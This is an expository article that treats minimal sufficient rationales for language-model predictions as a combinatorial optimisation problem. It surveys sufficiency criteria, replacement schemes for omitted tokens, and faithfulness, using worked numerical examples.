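# Minimal sufficient rationales for language-model predictions as a combinatorial optimisation problem

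## The smallest set of words that yields the same prediction

In research on explaining language models, a rationale is a subset of a model's input words that leads the model to the same prediction as the full text. Most long passages contain words that don't affect what the model predicts next, and a short rationale leaves them out. Finding the best rationale is an optimisation problem in which the goal is to preserve the prediction with as few words as possible.

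Strictly, the units are tokens, the pieces into which software cuts a text before a model processes it. A token can be a single character, part of a word, a whole word or a punctuation mark, and averages about four characters in English, according to OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens*. A language model computes a probability for each token that could come next after a run of tokens, its context. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives the example "So long and thanks for", after which "all" has a probability of .44, "the" .33, "your" .15 and "that" .08. The most probable token, here "all", is the argmax of the distribution. A rationale has to explain the prediction of the target token, which is the token the model ranks first given the full context.

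Vafa, Deng and colleagues (2021), in *Rationales for Sequential Predictions*, stated the problem for language models. Write the context as $y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}$ and the target token as $y_t$. A candidate rationale is a set $S$ of positions in the context, and $y_S$ stands for the tokens at those positions. An optimal rationale solves

$$\min_{S \subseteq \{1,\dots,t-1\}} |S| \quad \text{subject to} \quad \arg\max_{y'} \, p(y' \mid y_S) = y_t .$$

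The objective, $|S|$, is the number of tokens kept. It is minimised on the reasoning that people find a smaller rationale easier to interpret. The constraint is sufficiency: when the model has only the kept tokens, its most probable next token must still be $y_t$. Without this constraint, the empty set would always be optimal. The objective is also necessary because the full context satisfies the constraint but explains nothing. Each context token is either kept or dropped, so there are $2^{t-1}$ candidate subsets, which is 1,024 for a context of ten tokens and more than $10^{30}$ for a context of a hundred.

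A smallest sufficient subset always exists because the full context is sufficient and has finitely many subsets. There may be more than one, since different words can carry enough evidence for the same prediction, and Vafa and colleagues accept any of them. The problem is trivial for some models, such as a bigram model, which predicts each word from the previous word alone, but a large neural network requires a search.

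Their opening example is a sentence that begins "The Supreme Court on Tuesday rejected a challenge to the constitutionality". The model is OpenAI's GPT-2, released in 2019, and the target token is "constitutionality". The rationale consists of "Supreme", "Court", "challenge" and "the". It omits "Tuesday" and also "rejected", which makes sense because a court can also uphold a challenge to constitutionality.

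The rationale includes "the" because it is the last token of the context. GPT-2 is a transformer, the network design behind most current language models, and a transformer computes its next-token prediction from its internal representation of that last token. The token therefore has to stay, so Vafa and colleagues put it into every rationale from the start. If each of the ten context words counts as one token, the other nine are optional and 512 candidates remain. Vafa and colleagues found this rationale with a greedy search, which adds one token at a time and can end with more tokens than necessary. The example therefore shows that four tokens are enough for GPT-2 here, but it does not rule out three.

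### A four-token example

An invented case with four optional tokens is small enough to solve by eye. The last context token is always present and does not count towards a subset's size. A subset is sufficient here if it gives the target token a probability above 0.5. This makes the target the argmax, because no other token can then reach 0.5. A token can also be the argmax with a lower probability, as "all" was with .44, so this rule is somewhat stricter than the constraint in the formula.

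| Optional tokens kept | Probability of the target token | Sufficient subsets |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none .10 | – |
| 1 | {1} .20, {2} .25, {3} .40, {4} .15 | – |
| 2 | {1,2} .60, {1,3} .42, {1,4} .30, {2,3} .41, {2,4} .52, {3,4} .45 | {1,2}, {2,4} |
| 3 | {1,2,3} .48, {1,2,4} .65, {1,3,4} .70, {2,3,4} .55 | {1,2,4}, {1,3,4}, {2,3,4} |
| 4 | {1,2,3,4} .90 | {1,2,3,4} |

No single token gives the target a probability above .40, so a sufficient subset needs at least two. Two of the six pairs are sufficient, {1,2} and {2,4}, so these are the minimum rationales. The first gives the target a probability of .60 and the second only .52, but they tie because the objective counts only tokens. For the same reason, {1,3,4} ranks below both despite its probability of .70. The definition also allows a sufficient subset to become insufficient when a token is added. For example, adding token 3 to {1,2} lowers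 the probability to .48, so {1,2,3} fails.

### Where the definition came from

In language processing, "rationale" first referred to a person's reasons for choosing a label. *Rationalization for Explainable NLP* (2023), a survey, traces the practice to Zaidan, Eisner and Piatko's *Using “Annotator Rationales” to Improve Machine Learning for Text Categorization* (2007). They had annotators label film reviews as positive or negative and highlight the phrases that justified the label. For each highlighted phrase, they made a copy of the review without that phrase and trained a classifier to be less sure about the copy than about the original. Accuracy rose from 88.5% to 92.2% with the largest training set. The rationales were training inputs, meant to improve the classifier.

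In *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*, Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016) trained a system to produce rationales without any human highlights in the training data. A generator selects words from a text, and an encoder predicts the label from those words alone. The two are trained together, and the training loss combines the prediction error with penalties on long or scattered selections. Given a beer review with five stars for appearance, the system should return something like "a very pleasant ruby red-amber color". Lei and colleagues want a rationale to be "short and sufficient", which are the same two requirements as in the later formula. But the generator and encoder form a new model built to predict from rationales, so they don't explain why an existing classifier gave a certain answer.

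*What made you do this?* (Carter, Mueller and colleagues, 2019) treats the model as a fixed black box, a function $f$ that returns a score, and defines a decision as a score of at least some threshold $\tau$. A sufficient input subset is a smallest set of features $S$ with $f(x_S) \geq \tau$, where $x_S$ is the input with every other feature masked. The method requires running the model many times, but not retraining it or having access to its internals. After finding one subset, it masks those words and searches the rest for another. In one beer review, it found three subsets with no words in common, each of which alone supported a positive prediction for aroma.

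A classifier makes one prediction per text, so one rationale (or one such collection) is enough, but a language model makes a prediction at every position, and each has its own rationale. For example, "constitutionality" has one rationale and the "of" that follows it has another. Vafa and colleagues therefore could not directly reuse the generator and encoder of 2016. During training, a sequence model shares its internal representations across all the positions in a text, so a token restricted to its own rationale would still receive information from the rationales of earlier tokens. Separate representations would prevent this, but a transformer's computation per text would then grow with the cube of the text's length. Vafa and colleagues instead take an existing model, train it briefly to handle incomplete texts, and then search for a subset of words for each prediction separately.

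More recently, Vakilian, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Short-Context Dominance*, considered only unbroken runs of tokens at the end of the context, and looked for the shortest run from which a model still predicts the next token correctly and with a clear margin over the runner-up. This makes the search easy, because a context of $t-1$ tokens has only $t-1$ nonempty candidates instead of $2^{t-1}-1$. For 75–80% of the sequences they tested, which were up to 7,000 tokens long, the last 96 tokens or fewer were enough. They tested only sequences where the model was right and confident to begin with, so the figure describes the easier predictions. In these cases, 96 tokens is an upper bound on the size of the minimum rationale, and probably a loose one, since a run has to include every unhelpful word between the useful ones.

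### Written reasoning and importance scores

Much current writing on language models uses "rationale" differently, to mean the chain of thought that a model writes out before its answer. *What Does Chain-of-Thought Contribute at Probe Time?* (2026), for example, uses "CoT-style rationales" to mean generated text. Wiegreffe and Marasović (2021), in *Teach Me to Explain*, call subsets of the input "highlights" and written justifications "free-text explanations". One of their examples pairs the sentence "A white race dog wearing the number eight runs on the track" with the claim that the dog is running around his yard, and the correct label is "contradiction". A highlight can only mark words in those two sentences, but the free-text explanation, "A race track is not usually in someone's yard", adds general knowledge that neither sentence contains.

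Wiegreffe and Marasović report an argument for the name "highlight" from Alon Jacovi and Yoav Goldberg, who hold that "rationale" wrongly suggests human-like intent. The objection is fair, since a set of token positions is not a reason that anyone had, but "rationale" is still in use.

Applying the subset problem to a chain of thought combines the two senses. In *Uncovering the Representation Geometry of Minimal Cores in Overcomplete Reasoning Traces*, Chowdhury and Manocha (2026) split a model's written reasoning into steps and look for the minimal core, the smallest subset of steps that preserves the final answer. Greedy deletion removed 46% of the steps on average and preserved the original answer in 86% of cases. Here the written reasoning serves as the context, and the minimal core serves as the rationale.

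Importance scores are easy to confuse with rationales because both identify input tokens. Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, describe attribution methods as ones that "assign credit to input features". These methods give every token a number, which software often displays as a heat map over the text. The resulting ranking doesn't show how many of the top tokens are enough to yield the same prediction, or whether the top few work together. People use scores as a substitute for subsets mainly because scores take less computation. *Every Token Leaves a Ripple in the Stream of Thought* (2026), which is about shortening chains of thought, explains that choosing the best subset directly is combinatorial, so practical methods score the tokens one at a time and keep the highest-scoring ones.

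The four-token example shows how that can go wrong. Suppose a token's score is the target's probability when only that token is present. Tokens 3 and 2 score highest, with .40 and .25, but together they reach only .41 and fail. Suppose instead that the score is the loss in probability when only that token is removed from the full context. Then token 4 ranks first with a loss of .42 (from .90 to .48), followed by token 1 with .35, token 3 with .25 and token 2 with .20. The top two, {1,4}, give the target a probability of .30, the lowest of any pair, while token 2 ranks last even though it belongs to both minimum rationales. A token's effect depends on which others are present, and a single score per token cannot capture that. The probabilities are made up, so the example shows that this can happen but not how often it does.

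### Faithful and plausible

A rationale can look right to a reader and still misrepresent the model. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argue for separating two qualities that earlier researchers had named plausibility and faithfulness. An explanation is plausible to the extent that it convinces people, and faithful to the extent that it reflects the model's reasoning process. They give the example of a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and an explanation for it. If the explanation is plausible but unfaithful, the judge will trust a false account of the model, which may be worse than having no account.

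The Supreme Court rationale is highly plausible, since most readers would pick nearly the same words. But their agreement is evidence about readers rather than about GPT-2. Lei and colleagues also measured plausibility when they found, in their best-known result, that 96% of the words their system selected for a beer's appearance were in sentences people had marked as being about appearance. Jacovi and Goldberg would keep human judgement out of tests of faithfulness altogether, arguing that anyone who could recognise a faithful explanation by looking would already understand the model and not need one.

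The sufficiency constraint in the formula has the advantage of depending on the model's output rather than anyone's opinion, so a rationale full of commas and stray articles passes if the model still makes the same prediction. However, the constraint tests only behaviour. Carter and colleagues state that their subsets point to the information a model uses and do not summarise the operations it carries out, and Chowdhury and Manocha describe their aim as "behavioral rather than mechanistic". Researchers also often require more than sufficiency before they count a highlight as faithful. Wiegreffe and Marasović give the common standard as sufficiency plus comprehensiveness, which requires that the text without the highlighted words no longer supports the prediction. A minimum rationale only has to be sufficient.

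Jacovi and Goldberg also argue that faithfulness should be treated as a matter of degree rather than a yes-or-no property. An explanation approximates the model's reasoning and loses information, so anyone who looks hard enough will always find inputs where the two diverge. They propose asking how faithful a method is for particular models, tasks and inputs. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) takes the same graded view of verbal descriptions of what a model is doing, and warns that a description such as "the model is deciding to soften bad news" can be very plausible and still unfaithful.

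## Sufficiency: what counts as preserving the prediction

Vafa and colleagues count a prediction as preserved if the target token is still the most probable one. Other researchers require the target to keep a certain probability, or require the probabilities of all possible next tokens to stay roughly the same. Some researchers replace the omitted tokens with a fixed filler, some draw random replacements, and some require the prediction to be preserved under every allowed replacement. These choices determine which subsets are sufficient, and therefore the size of the smallest one.

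### The top token and its probability

Chowdhury and Manocha call the top-token criterion answer-preserving sufficiency. It requires only the model's answer, so it works with commercial models whose probabilities are unavailable. They describe it as coarse, since two subsets can produce the same answer with very different confidence. Suppose a model gives the target a probability of .97 after the full context but only .06 after four tokens from that context, and no other token gets more than .05. The four tokens are sufficient, although they account for very little of the model's confidence.

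The criterion can also be too strict. If the two most likely tokens have probabilities of .34 and .33 given the full context, a subset that swaps those probabilities fails, even though the model's output distribution has hardly changed.

A probability threshold like the one Carter and colleagues used rules out the collapse from .97 to .06. For a next-token prediction, it requires $p(y_t \mid y_S) \geq \tau$, and the size of the rationale depends on $\tau$. In the four-token example, the smallest rationale has two tokens when $\tau$ is just above .5, three when it is .65, and all four when it is .75. Carter and colleagues used .85 for positive aroma predictions in the beer reviews.

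A fixed threshold does not depend on how confident the model was given the full context. With $\tau = .5$, no rationale exists for "all" after "So long and thanks for", because even the full context gives it a probability of only .44. Carter and colleagues avoid this by explaining only inputs whose full score reaches the threshold. If the full context gives the target .99, the same threshold accepts a subset that gives it only .5. Vakilian and colleagues instead require a lead of .2 over the runner-up, but "all" fails that test too, because it leads "the" by only .11.

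Neither rule constrains how the remaining probability is distributed. Suppose a model completes a film review with "good" at .6 and "great" at .3, while a subset of the review gives "good" .6 and "bad" .3. The target has the same probability and the same lead, but the prediction is now much less certain about whether the reviewer liked the film.

### The whole distribution

Chowdhury and Manocha's stricter alternative, distribution-preserving sufficiency, compares the probabilities of all possible outputs. In the notation for next-token prediction, it requires

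$$D\big(p(\cdot \mid y_S),\; p(\cdot \mid y_{<t})\big) \leq \varepsilon ,$$

where $y_{<t}$ is the full context, $\varepsilon$ is a tolerance and $D$ is a divergence, a number that is zero for identical distributions and grows as they differ. Vakilian and colleagues used the Jensen–Shannon distance,

$$\mathrm{JSD}(p_1, p_2) = \sqrt{\tfrac12\,\mathrm{KL}(p_1 \,\|\, q) + \tfrac12\,\mathrm{KL}(p_2 \,\|\, q)}, \qquad q = \tfrac12 (p_1 + p_2).$$

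Here $\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_i p_i \log (p_i/q_i)$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The calculation averages the two distributions, measures how far each is from that average, and combines the results.

With a distance limit of .2 instead of the top-token rule, most predictions still needed only a short stretch of recent text, but the pattern was less extreme. With a limit of .1, the pattern flattened out, and many predictions needed either very little context or almost all of it, mainly in the shorter documents. This flattening appeared with sampling methods that keep many candidate tokens. With greedy decoding, tightening the limit from .2 to .1 makes no difference, because greedy decoding puts all the probability on the top token and the distance between two such distributions is either zero or the maximum.

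These lengths are for unbroken runs of text. Even if a rationale can be any subset of the text, a stricter limit can never give a smaller minimum rationale, because every subset within .1 of the original distribution is also within .2.

A divergence limit also rejects subsets that make the prediction too certain. If the full context gives the target a probability of .6 and a subset gives it .95, the subset may fail because it omits words that lowered the target's probability. This seems right if the aim is to explain the whole predicted distribution, but irrelevant if it is to explain why one token ranked first.

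A rationale can preserve a prediction exactly and still lose information about how that prediction would change with new evidence. In *Same Answer, Different Future*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied how language models predict coin tosses, for which probability theory gives the ideal answer. An ideal observer who initially considers every bias of the coin equally likely, and then sees $k$ heads in $n$ tosses, gives heads a probability of $(k+1)/(n+2)$ on the next toss. This probability is .5 after twenty heads in forty tosses, after one head in two, and before any tosses. The empty set is therefore a sufficient rationale for the observer's prediction after the forty tosses, even with $\varepsilon = 0$. Yet one more head would raise the forecast to .51 after the forty tosses, to .6 after the two, and to .67 after none.

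Real models have a similar problem. Li and colleagues gave models either a written-out record of 64 tosses or a summary of its counts, which an ideal observer would treat as the same evidence. They matched the two so that the model's current estimate was the same for both, then added the same sixteen new tosses. In five of six models, the estimate for one form shifted 1.6 to 2.5 times as much as the estimate for the other. The experiment compared two forms of the same evidence rather than a text and a subset of it, so it doesn't measure how often rationales have this flaw. But it shows that two inputs with the same output can produce different outputs once the same text is added to both, and none of the criteria here test for that.

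### Long answers

A chatbot's answer has many tokens, and a single rationale for all of it has to preserve them jointly. The usual measure is the probability of the whole response. Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026), in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, write it as a product over tokens:

$$p(Y \mid C, X) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(y_t \mid C, X, y_{<t}).$$

$C$ is the context, $X$ is the question, and $Y$ is a response of $T$ tokens, of which $y_{<t}$ are the ones before position $t$. *ContextCite* (2024) uses the logarithm of this probability to measure how much a response depends on particular sources in the context. Chuang, Cohen-Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SelfCite*, use it to judge citations. For a statement $r$ and the set $E$ of sentences cited for it, they calculate

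$$\text{Prob-Hold} = \log p(r \mid E) - \log p(r \mid C).$$

A Prob-Hold of zero means the cited sentences support the statement as well as the whole context does. A negative value means the cited sentences are missing something, and a positive value means the model is more likely to write the statement without the other sentences. Prob-Hold has no built-in cut-off, so anyone who uses it as a sufficiency constraint has to decide how far below zero the score may fall.

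That decision is awkward because small losses multiply. If the probability of every token in a 100-token answer falls from .95 to .90, the model would still choose each of them, but the probability of the whole answer falls by a factor of more than 200. The probability of the whole answer can also hide a serious loss at one token. Suppose the one token that matters, perhaps a "not" or a year, falls from .99 to .01, while the other 99 rise from .95 to .995. The probability of the whole answer barely changes, although the model would now write something else in place of that token. Dividing the log-probability by the number of tokens makes long and short answers comparable, but it doesn't reveal a loss at a single important token.

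Another complication is that each factor in the product depends on the earlier tokens of the response, which remain in the input when parts of the context are removed. Chuang and colleagues likewise keep the earlier statements when they score a later one. If the first sentence of an answer repeats a fact from the context, the model can copy the fact from that sentence, so the second sentence may need no context.

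All these criteria compare the model's output on a subset with its own output on the full context. If the model is wrong, a sufficient subset has to preserve the mistake, as an explanation of the model should. Trinh and colleagues instead want to find the passages that support a correct answer, and they argue that likelihood is a poor guide to those. One of their examples is a passage of software documentation stating that the command `df.append()` works in version 1.x of pandas, a data-analysis library. A model that learned this in training gives the same answer without the passage, so a minimum rationale could omit the sentence a reader would want to check. They propose scoring a subset by the share of the full context's accuracy gain that it recovers on its own.

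### Fixed, random and worst-case replacements

So far, the probability given a subset, $p(\cdot \mid y_S)$, has meant the model's output when it has only the kept tokens. Bassan, Eliav and Gur (2025), in *Explain Yourself, Briefly! Self-Explaining Neural Networks with Concise Sufficient Reasons*, sort earlier methods into three kinds by how they treat the features outside the subset. For a language model, the features are tokens. Let $f(x)$ be the model's scores for the possible classes, which for a language model are the possible next tokens, and let $(x_S; z_{\bar S})$ be the input with values from $x$ at the positions in $S$ and from $z$ elsewhere.

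Baseline sufficiency uses one fixed $z$:

$$\arg\max_j f(x_S; z_{\bar S})_j = \arg\max_j f(x)_j .$$

This test takes the least computation, one run of the model per subset, but its result depends heavily on the filler. Bassan and colleagues suggest the mask token, which some transformers are trained on as a stand-in for missing words. Carter and colleagues replaced each missing feature with its average value, after finding that zeros affected predictions more. Sometimes the filler alone is enough to produce the original prediction. Carter and colleagues' method then returns no subset, on the grounds that the decision is a default and it is hard to say which part of the input is responsible. Under the formula, the empty set would be the minimum rationale.

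Probabilistic sufficiency draws the replacements from a distribution $\mathcal{D}$ and allows a small share of failures, $\delta$:

$$\Pr_{z \sim \mathcal{D}}\Big[\arg\max_j f(z)_j = \arg\max_j f(x)_j \;\Big|\; z_S = x_S\Big] \geq 1 - \delta .$$

(In *Unifying Formal Explanations* (2026), $\delta$ is the share of successes required, so the strict case is $\delta = 1$ there and $\delta = 0$ here.) The best-known method of this kind is Anchors, by Marco Tulio Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin. An early version, *Nothing Else Matters* (2016), defines the precision of an anchor as the probability that the prediction stays the same when the anchor holds and everything else varies at random. The method searches for the shortest anchor whose precision meets a threshold, which was .95 in the tests of the 2018 version, according to *GANchors* (2019). For an arbitrary model and distribution,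 nobody can calculate the precision exactly, so the method estimates it from samples. An anchor therefore comes with two probabilities, that the prediction stays the same and that the estimate is right.

*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) proves that an anchor with a precision of exactly 1 is informative, meaning roughly that it narrows down what function the model could be computing. This holds for any kind of function. If the precision is below 1, so that some failures are permitted, an anchor may be uninformative when the model could be arbitrarily complex, such as a decision tree of unlimited size.

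Sufficiency also depends on the choice of distribution. *Causal Explanations and XAI* (Beckers, 2022) gives the example of a bank that grants a loan if income plus five times savings exceeds 225,000. Only people with savings above 1,000,000 take out a safety deposit box, so everyone with a box gets a loan, and having a box is an anchor. But this guarantee holds only for realistic combinations of features. Someone who takes out a box on the bank's advice, without the savings, may be refused. A similar problem arises in text because words predict one another. Given "Supreme", a realistic sampler would often fill the next gap with "Court", so "Supreme" alone could appear to carry the evidence of both words. Drawing each word independently avoids this but produces unrealistic text.

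Counting how often the prediction survives also differs from averaging the model's probabilities over the replacements. Suppose the target gets .9 under half of the replacements and .3 under the other half, where a rival token gets .7. The target ranks first on average, with .6, but it ranks first in only half of the cases. Conversely, a target that always ranks first with a probability of .4 has a success rate of 1 but an average of only .4. Vafa and colleagues' formula corresponds to averaging, because the true probability of a token given only part of a text is an average over what the missing part might have been. *Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* (2024) also averages, and calls a subset $\varepsilon$-sufficient if the average output is within $\varepsilon$ of the original.

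### Guarantees against every replacement

Robust sufficiency allows no failures within a set of permitted inputs. Bassan and colleagues define that set as a ball of radius $\epsilon$ around the original input:

$$\forall z \text{ with } \|x - z\|_p \leq \epsilon: \quad \arg\max_j f(x_S; z_{\bar S})_j = \arg\max_j f(x)_j .$$

With no limit on the radius, this becomes the abductive explanation, a term from logic. In *Abduction-Based Explanations for Machine Learning Models*, Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2018) translate the model into a set of logical constraints $\mathcal{F}$ and write the input as a list of feature values. An explanation is a part $C$ of that list which, together with the model, entails the prediction $\mathcal{E}$, written $C \wedge \mathcal{F} \models \mathcal{E}$. For example, they consider a model that takes two integers and outputs 2 if both are zero or less,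 and 1 otherwise. For the input (3, 2) the output is 1, and either value alone is an explanation, because one positive integer guarantees that output whatever the other integer is.

Such a guarantee is attractive in safety-critical systems but demanding for text. A neural network represents each word as an embedding, a list of numbers that defines a point in a high-dimensional space. In *On Guaranteed Optimal Robust Explanations for NLP Models*, La Malfa, Zbrzezny and colleagues (2021) argue that if the omitted words could move anywhere in that space, the only explanation would usually be the entire input. Their optimal robust explanations therefore limit how far each omitted word can move. A subset $E$ of the words is robust if the classifier's answer stays the same for every permitted movement of the other words, and optimal if it also has the lowest cost among robust subsets. When all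 words have the same cost, the optimal explanation is the shortest robust one.

Limiting how far the omitted words' embeddings can move doesn't always give a smaller explanation. For the review "the gorgeously elaborate continuation of the lord of the rings", the smallest robust explanation was the whole review even at a radius of .1. So for each word, shifting its embedding by at most .1 could change the prediction even when all the other words stayed fixed. This is at least as much evidence that the classifier was fragile on this review as that it needed "of" and "the". Most points within that radius also don't correspond to any word, so a subset can fail because of an input that nobody could type. La Malfa and colleagues offer an alternative in which each omitted word can move only within a box drawn around its nearest neighbours in the embedding space. This ties the limit to actual words,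 although the box still contains points between them.

They also prove that a robust explanation, used as an anchor, always has a precision of 1 if the anchor's random replacements come from the permitted set. An anchor found in practice may not be robust, because the precision threshold is below 1 and precision is estimated from samples. Many anchors in their tests were not robust. The classifiers they tested were fairly small networks that judged sentiment in texts of up to 100 words.

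The terminology has since become looser. For example, *FAME* (2026) uses "abductive explanation" for a guarantee that holds only within a limited perturbation domain, which is closer to La Malfa and colleagues' definition than to the original. The table lists the main definitions by the two choices each involves.

| Definition | Omitted features | Required output |
|---|---|---|
| Vafa and colleagues | averaged over, in principle | same top token |
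| Carter and colleagues | fixed at their average values | score of at least τ |
| Anchors | drawn at random | same class in most draws |
| *Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* | drawn at random | average output within ε of the original |
| Ignatiev and colleagues | any value | same class every time |
| La Malfa and colleagues | any value within set limits | same class every time |

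### One prediction, several sizes

Vafa and colleagues tested their training method on an artificial language simple enough to compare the criteria exactly. Each text consists of 17 random bits, an equals sign, and a final bit that gives the majority. Our example input has ten ones and seven zeros, so the target token is 1. The equals sign is the last context token, so it always stays in the rationale and doesn't count towards its size. We also assume that the model is compatible, which means it gives the true probability of the target for any subset of the bits, though ordinary training does not ensure this.

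If the subset contains $k$ ones and no zeros, the other $17-k$ bits are like fair coin tosses, and the majority is 1 if at least $9-k$ of them come up 1. The probability of the target is therefore

$$p_k = \sum_{i=9-k}^{17-k} \binom{17-k}{i}\, 2^{-(17-k)} .$$

With no bits observed, the two answers tie at .5. One observed 1 raises the probability to .598, and each further 1 raises it, to .696, .788, .867, .927, .967, .989, .998 and 1 with nine ones. An observed 0 would lower it, so the smallest subsets contain only ones.

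| Criterion | Bits needed |
|---|---|
| Target is the top token | 1 |
| Target leads by at least .2 | 2 |
| Target has a probability of at least .9 | 5 |
| Jensen–Shannon distance of at most .2 | 5 |
| Jensen–Shannon distance of at most .1 | 7 |
| Prediction survives every replacement (robust) | 9 |
| Omitted bits set to 0 (baseline) | 9 |
| Omitted bits set to 1 (baseline) | 0 |

Under the top-token criterion, a single 1 is sufficient, although the target's probability is then only slightly above chance, compared with 1 after the full context. Requiring a lead of at least .2 doubles the size to two bits, because one bit gives a lead of only .196. The .9 threshold requires five bits, since four reach only .867. In this example, the .9 threshold gives the same result as probabilistic sufficiency with $\delta = .1$, because the 17 bits determine the majority and the target's probability is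 therefore the share of completions in which the target wins.

Robust sufficiency requires keeping nine ones, because if only eight are kept, the other nine bits could all be 0, which would reverse the majority. Filling the gaps with zeros produces this worst case, so it also requires nine. Filling them with ones produces a majority of ones even when no input bits are kept, so the minimum rationale is empty. Nothing in the definition of the language makes 0 a more neutral filler than 1.

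As in the four-token example, adding a token to a sufficient subset can make it insufficient. Here, adding an observed 0 next to the single 1 brings the probability back to .5. *Sufficient and Necessary Explanations* has a stronger condition, super-sufficiency, which requires a subset to remain sufficient when any other features are added. With a tolerance of .1 around the original probability, ordinary sufficiency requires five bits and super-sufficiency requires nine, the same as a robust guarantee.

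The minimum rationale for this one prediction thus ranges from zero to nine bits, even though the input is the same and the search makes no errors. The size of a rationale is meaningful only once its author states the output criterion and how omitted tokens are treated, and average sizes from two papers are comparable only if the papers use the same criterion and treatment.

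## Omitted tokens: how a model is run on part of a text

The sufficiency constraint depends on $p(y_t \mid y_S)$, the probability of the next token given only the tokens in $S$. GPT-2 and similar models instead compute $f(y_t \mid y_{<t})$, the probability of the next token given the complete preceding context, so researchers need a way to obtain $p$ from $f$.

### The exact calculation

Strictly, omitting a token means averaging over everything it could have been, a step called marginalisation. Take a text of three tokens in which $y_3$ is the target and the candidate rationale contains only $y_1$. Vafa and colleagues write

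$$p(y_3 \mid y_1) = \sum_k f(y_3 \mid y_1, y_2 = k)\, f(y_2 = k \mid y_1).$$

The sum runs over every token $k$ in the vocabulary, and each term is the target's probability with $k$ in the gap, multiplied by the probability that $k$ follows $y_1$. Suppose a text begins with "ice", and the next word is "cream" with probability .6 or "hockey" with probability .4. The target "melts" has a probability of .5 after "ice cream" and .05 after "ice hockey". Given "ice" alone, the probability of "melts" as the third word is .6 × .5 + .4 × .05 = .32.

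This is the easy case, and it doesn't arise in practice, because a transformer's rationale has to keep the last context token, which here is $y_2$. Omitting $y_1$ instead requires Bayes' rule:

$$p(y_3 \mid y_2) = \frac{\sum_k f(y_3 \mid y_1 = k, y_2)\, f(y_2 \mid y_1 = k)\, f(y_1 = k)}{\sum_k f(y_2 \mid y_1 = k)\, f(y_1 = k)} .$$

Each candidate $k$ for the first token is now weighted in proportion to the probability that the text begins with $k$ followed by $y_2$. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so one gap takes about 50,000 runs of the model, two gaps take 2.5 billion, and ten take about $10^{47}$. A four-token rationale from a 100-token context leaves 96 gaps.

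### Ways to leave a token out

Researchers therefore run the model on an altered input and use the output as an estimate. The table lists five common alterations. Attention, in the second row, is the step where a transformer combines information from different tokens.

| Method | What happens to an omitted token | Complication |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | It disappears and the later tokens move up | Distances between the kept words change |
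| Attention masking | It keeps its place, but the other tokens get no information from it | Complete training texts have no such gaps |
| Mask token | A special token marks the gap | GPT-2 and similar models did not have one in training |
| Zero vector | Its embedding becomes a list of zeros | No real token has this embedding |
| Sampled replacements | A second model fills the gap several times, and the predictions are averaged | It is slow and depends on the second model |

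*Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation* (2025) uses attention masking because deletion shifts the other tokens' positions and requires tokenising the text again. According to *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026), many implementations substitute a filler to keep the length or the tokenisation stable. There is no standard filler. *DMDIntel* (2026) uses whitespace, and *Tracing the Evidence* (2026) uses the padding token, which normally evens out the lengths of texts that a model processes together. Walker and Ewetz replaced whole sentences with end-of-sequence tokens. These normally mark the end of a text, so a row of them in the middle of a prompt is hardly neutral. People who can reach a model only through a company's interface cannot mask attention or zero an embedding, because both require access to the model's internals.

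For GPT-2, Vafa and colleagues feed the model only the kept tokens. This avoids processing tokens that attention masking would then hide, and it cut the average time to find a rationale from 1.22 seconds to 0.30 seconds.

### Inputs unlike the training data

All these shortcuts can produce out-of-distribution inputs, which differ from anything the model processed in training. OpenAI trained GPT-2 on complete contexts, so a token in position 50 always had 49 others before it, and training did not determine what the network should output without them. Vafa and colleagues gave GPT-2 the single token "the" and varied its position number. The predictions were reasonable when the token was in first position, but in any other position the most probable next token was "the" again. Real English almost never repeats the word, so the exact calculation, applied to a model that predicts English well,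 would not give that answer.

A search that relies on such outputs can reject a subset that carries enough evidence, or accept one only because the model responds oddly to incomplete text. The errors can also favour some classes over others. *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (Sridhar, Xue and Wong, 2026) measures this missingness bias as the change in how often a classifier chooses each class when parts of its inputs are missing. In the paper's opening example, an image classifier correctly finds a brain tumour in a scan, but switches to "healthy" when irrelevant parts of the image are blacked out, even though the tumour is still visible.

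These outputs aren't obviously errors, though, because GPT-2 does rank "the" first on that input. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, accept that, for a single trained model, replacing the words undoubtedly caused the prediction to change. They object that people expect an explanation to show what the model learned from its data, but on an unfamiliar kind of input, the output depends heavily on the random initial weights and on technical settings that nobody meant to explain.

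Hase and colleagues give the example of Google's BERT model, trained to classify the sentiment of single words. Masking the word leaves only the mask token, so every explanation compares the model's output for a word with its output for the mask token. The mask token never appeared in the sentiment training data, so that data did little to determine the model's output for it. They call such explanations socially misaligned, Jacovi and Goldberg's term for explanations that convey a different kind of information from what people think they convey.

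### Training on random subsets

Vafa and colleagues' remedy is to make incomplete texts familiar by training the model on them. The ideal objective is to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{y_{1:T} \sim F}\; \mathbb{E}_{S \sim \mathrm{Unif}} \left[ \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log f(y_t \mid y_{S_{<t}}) \right],$$

where $F$ is the distribution of real texts, $S$ is a random subset of positions, and $S_{<t}$ contains the members of $S$ before position $t$. For any given fragment, the average log-probability is highest when $f$ equals the true conditional probability. A network that reached the optimum would therefore be compatible, and one run on a fragment would replace the whole sum.

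Choosing uniformly among all subsets is equivalent to tossing a coin for each token. GPT-2 takes up to 1,024 tokens, and at that length nearly every subset contains about half of them. Vafa and colleagues calculate that 99% of subsets would have between 464 and 560 tokens, and that the probability of fewer than ten is below $10^{-284}$. The model would therefore never be trained on a context as short as a typical rationale.

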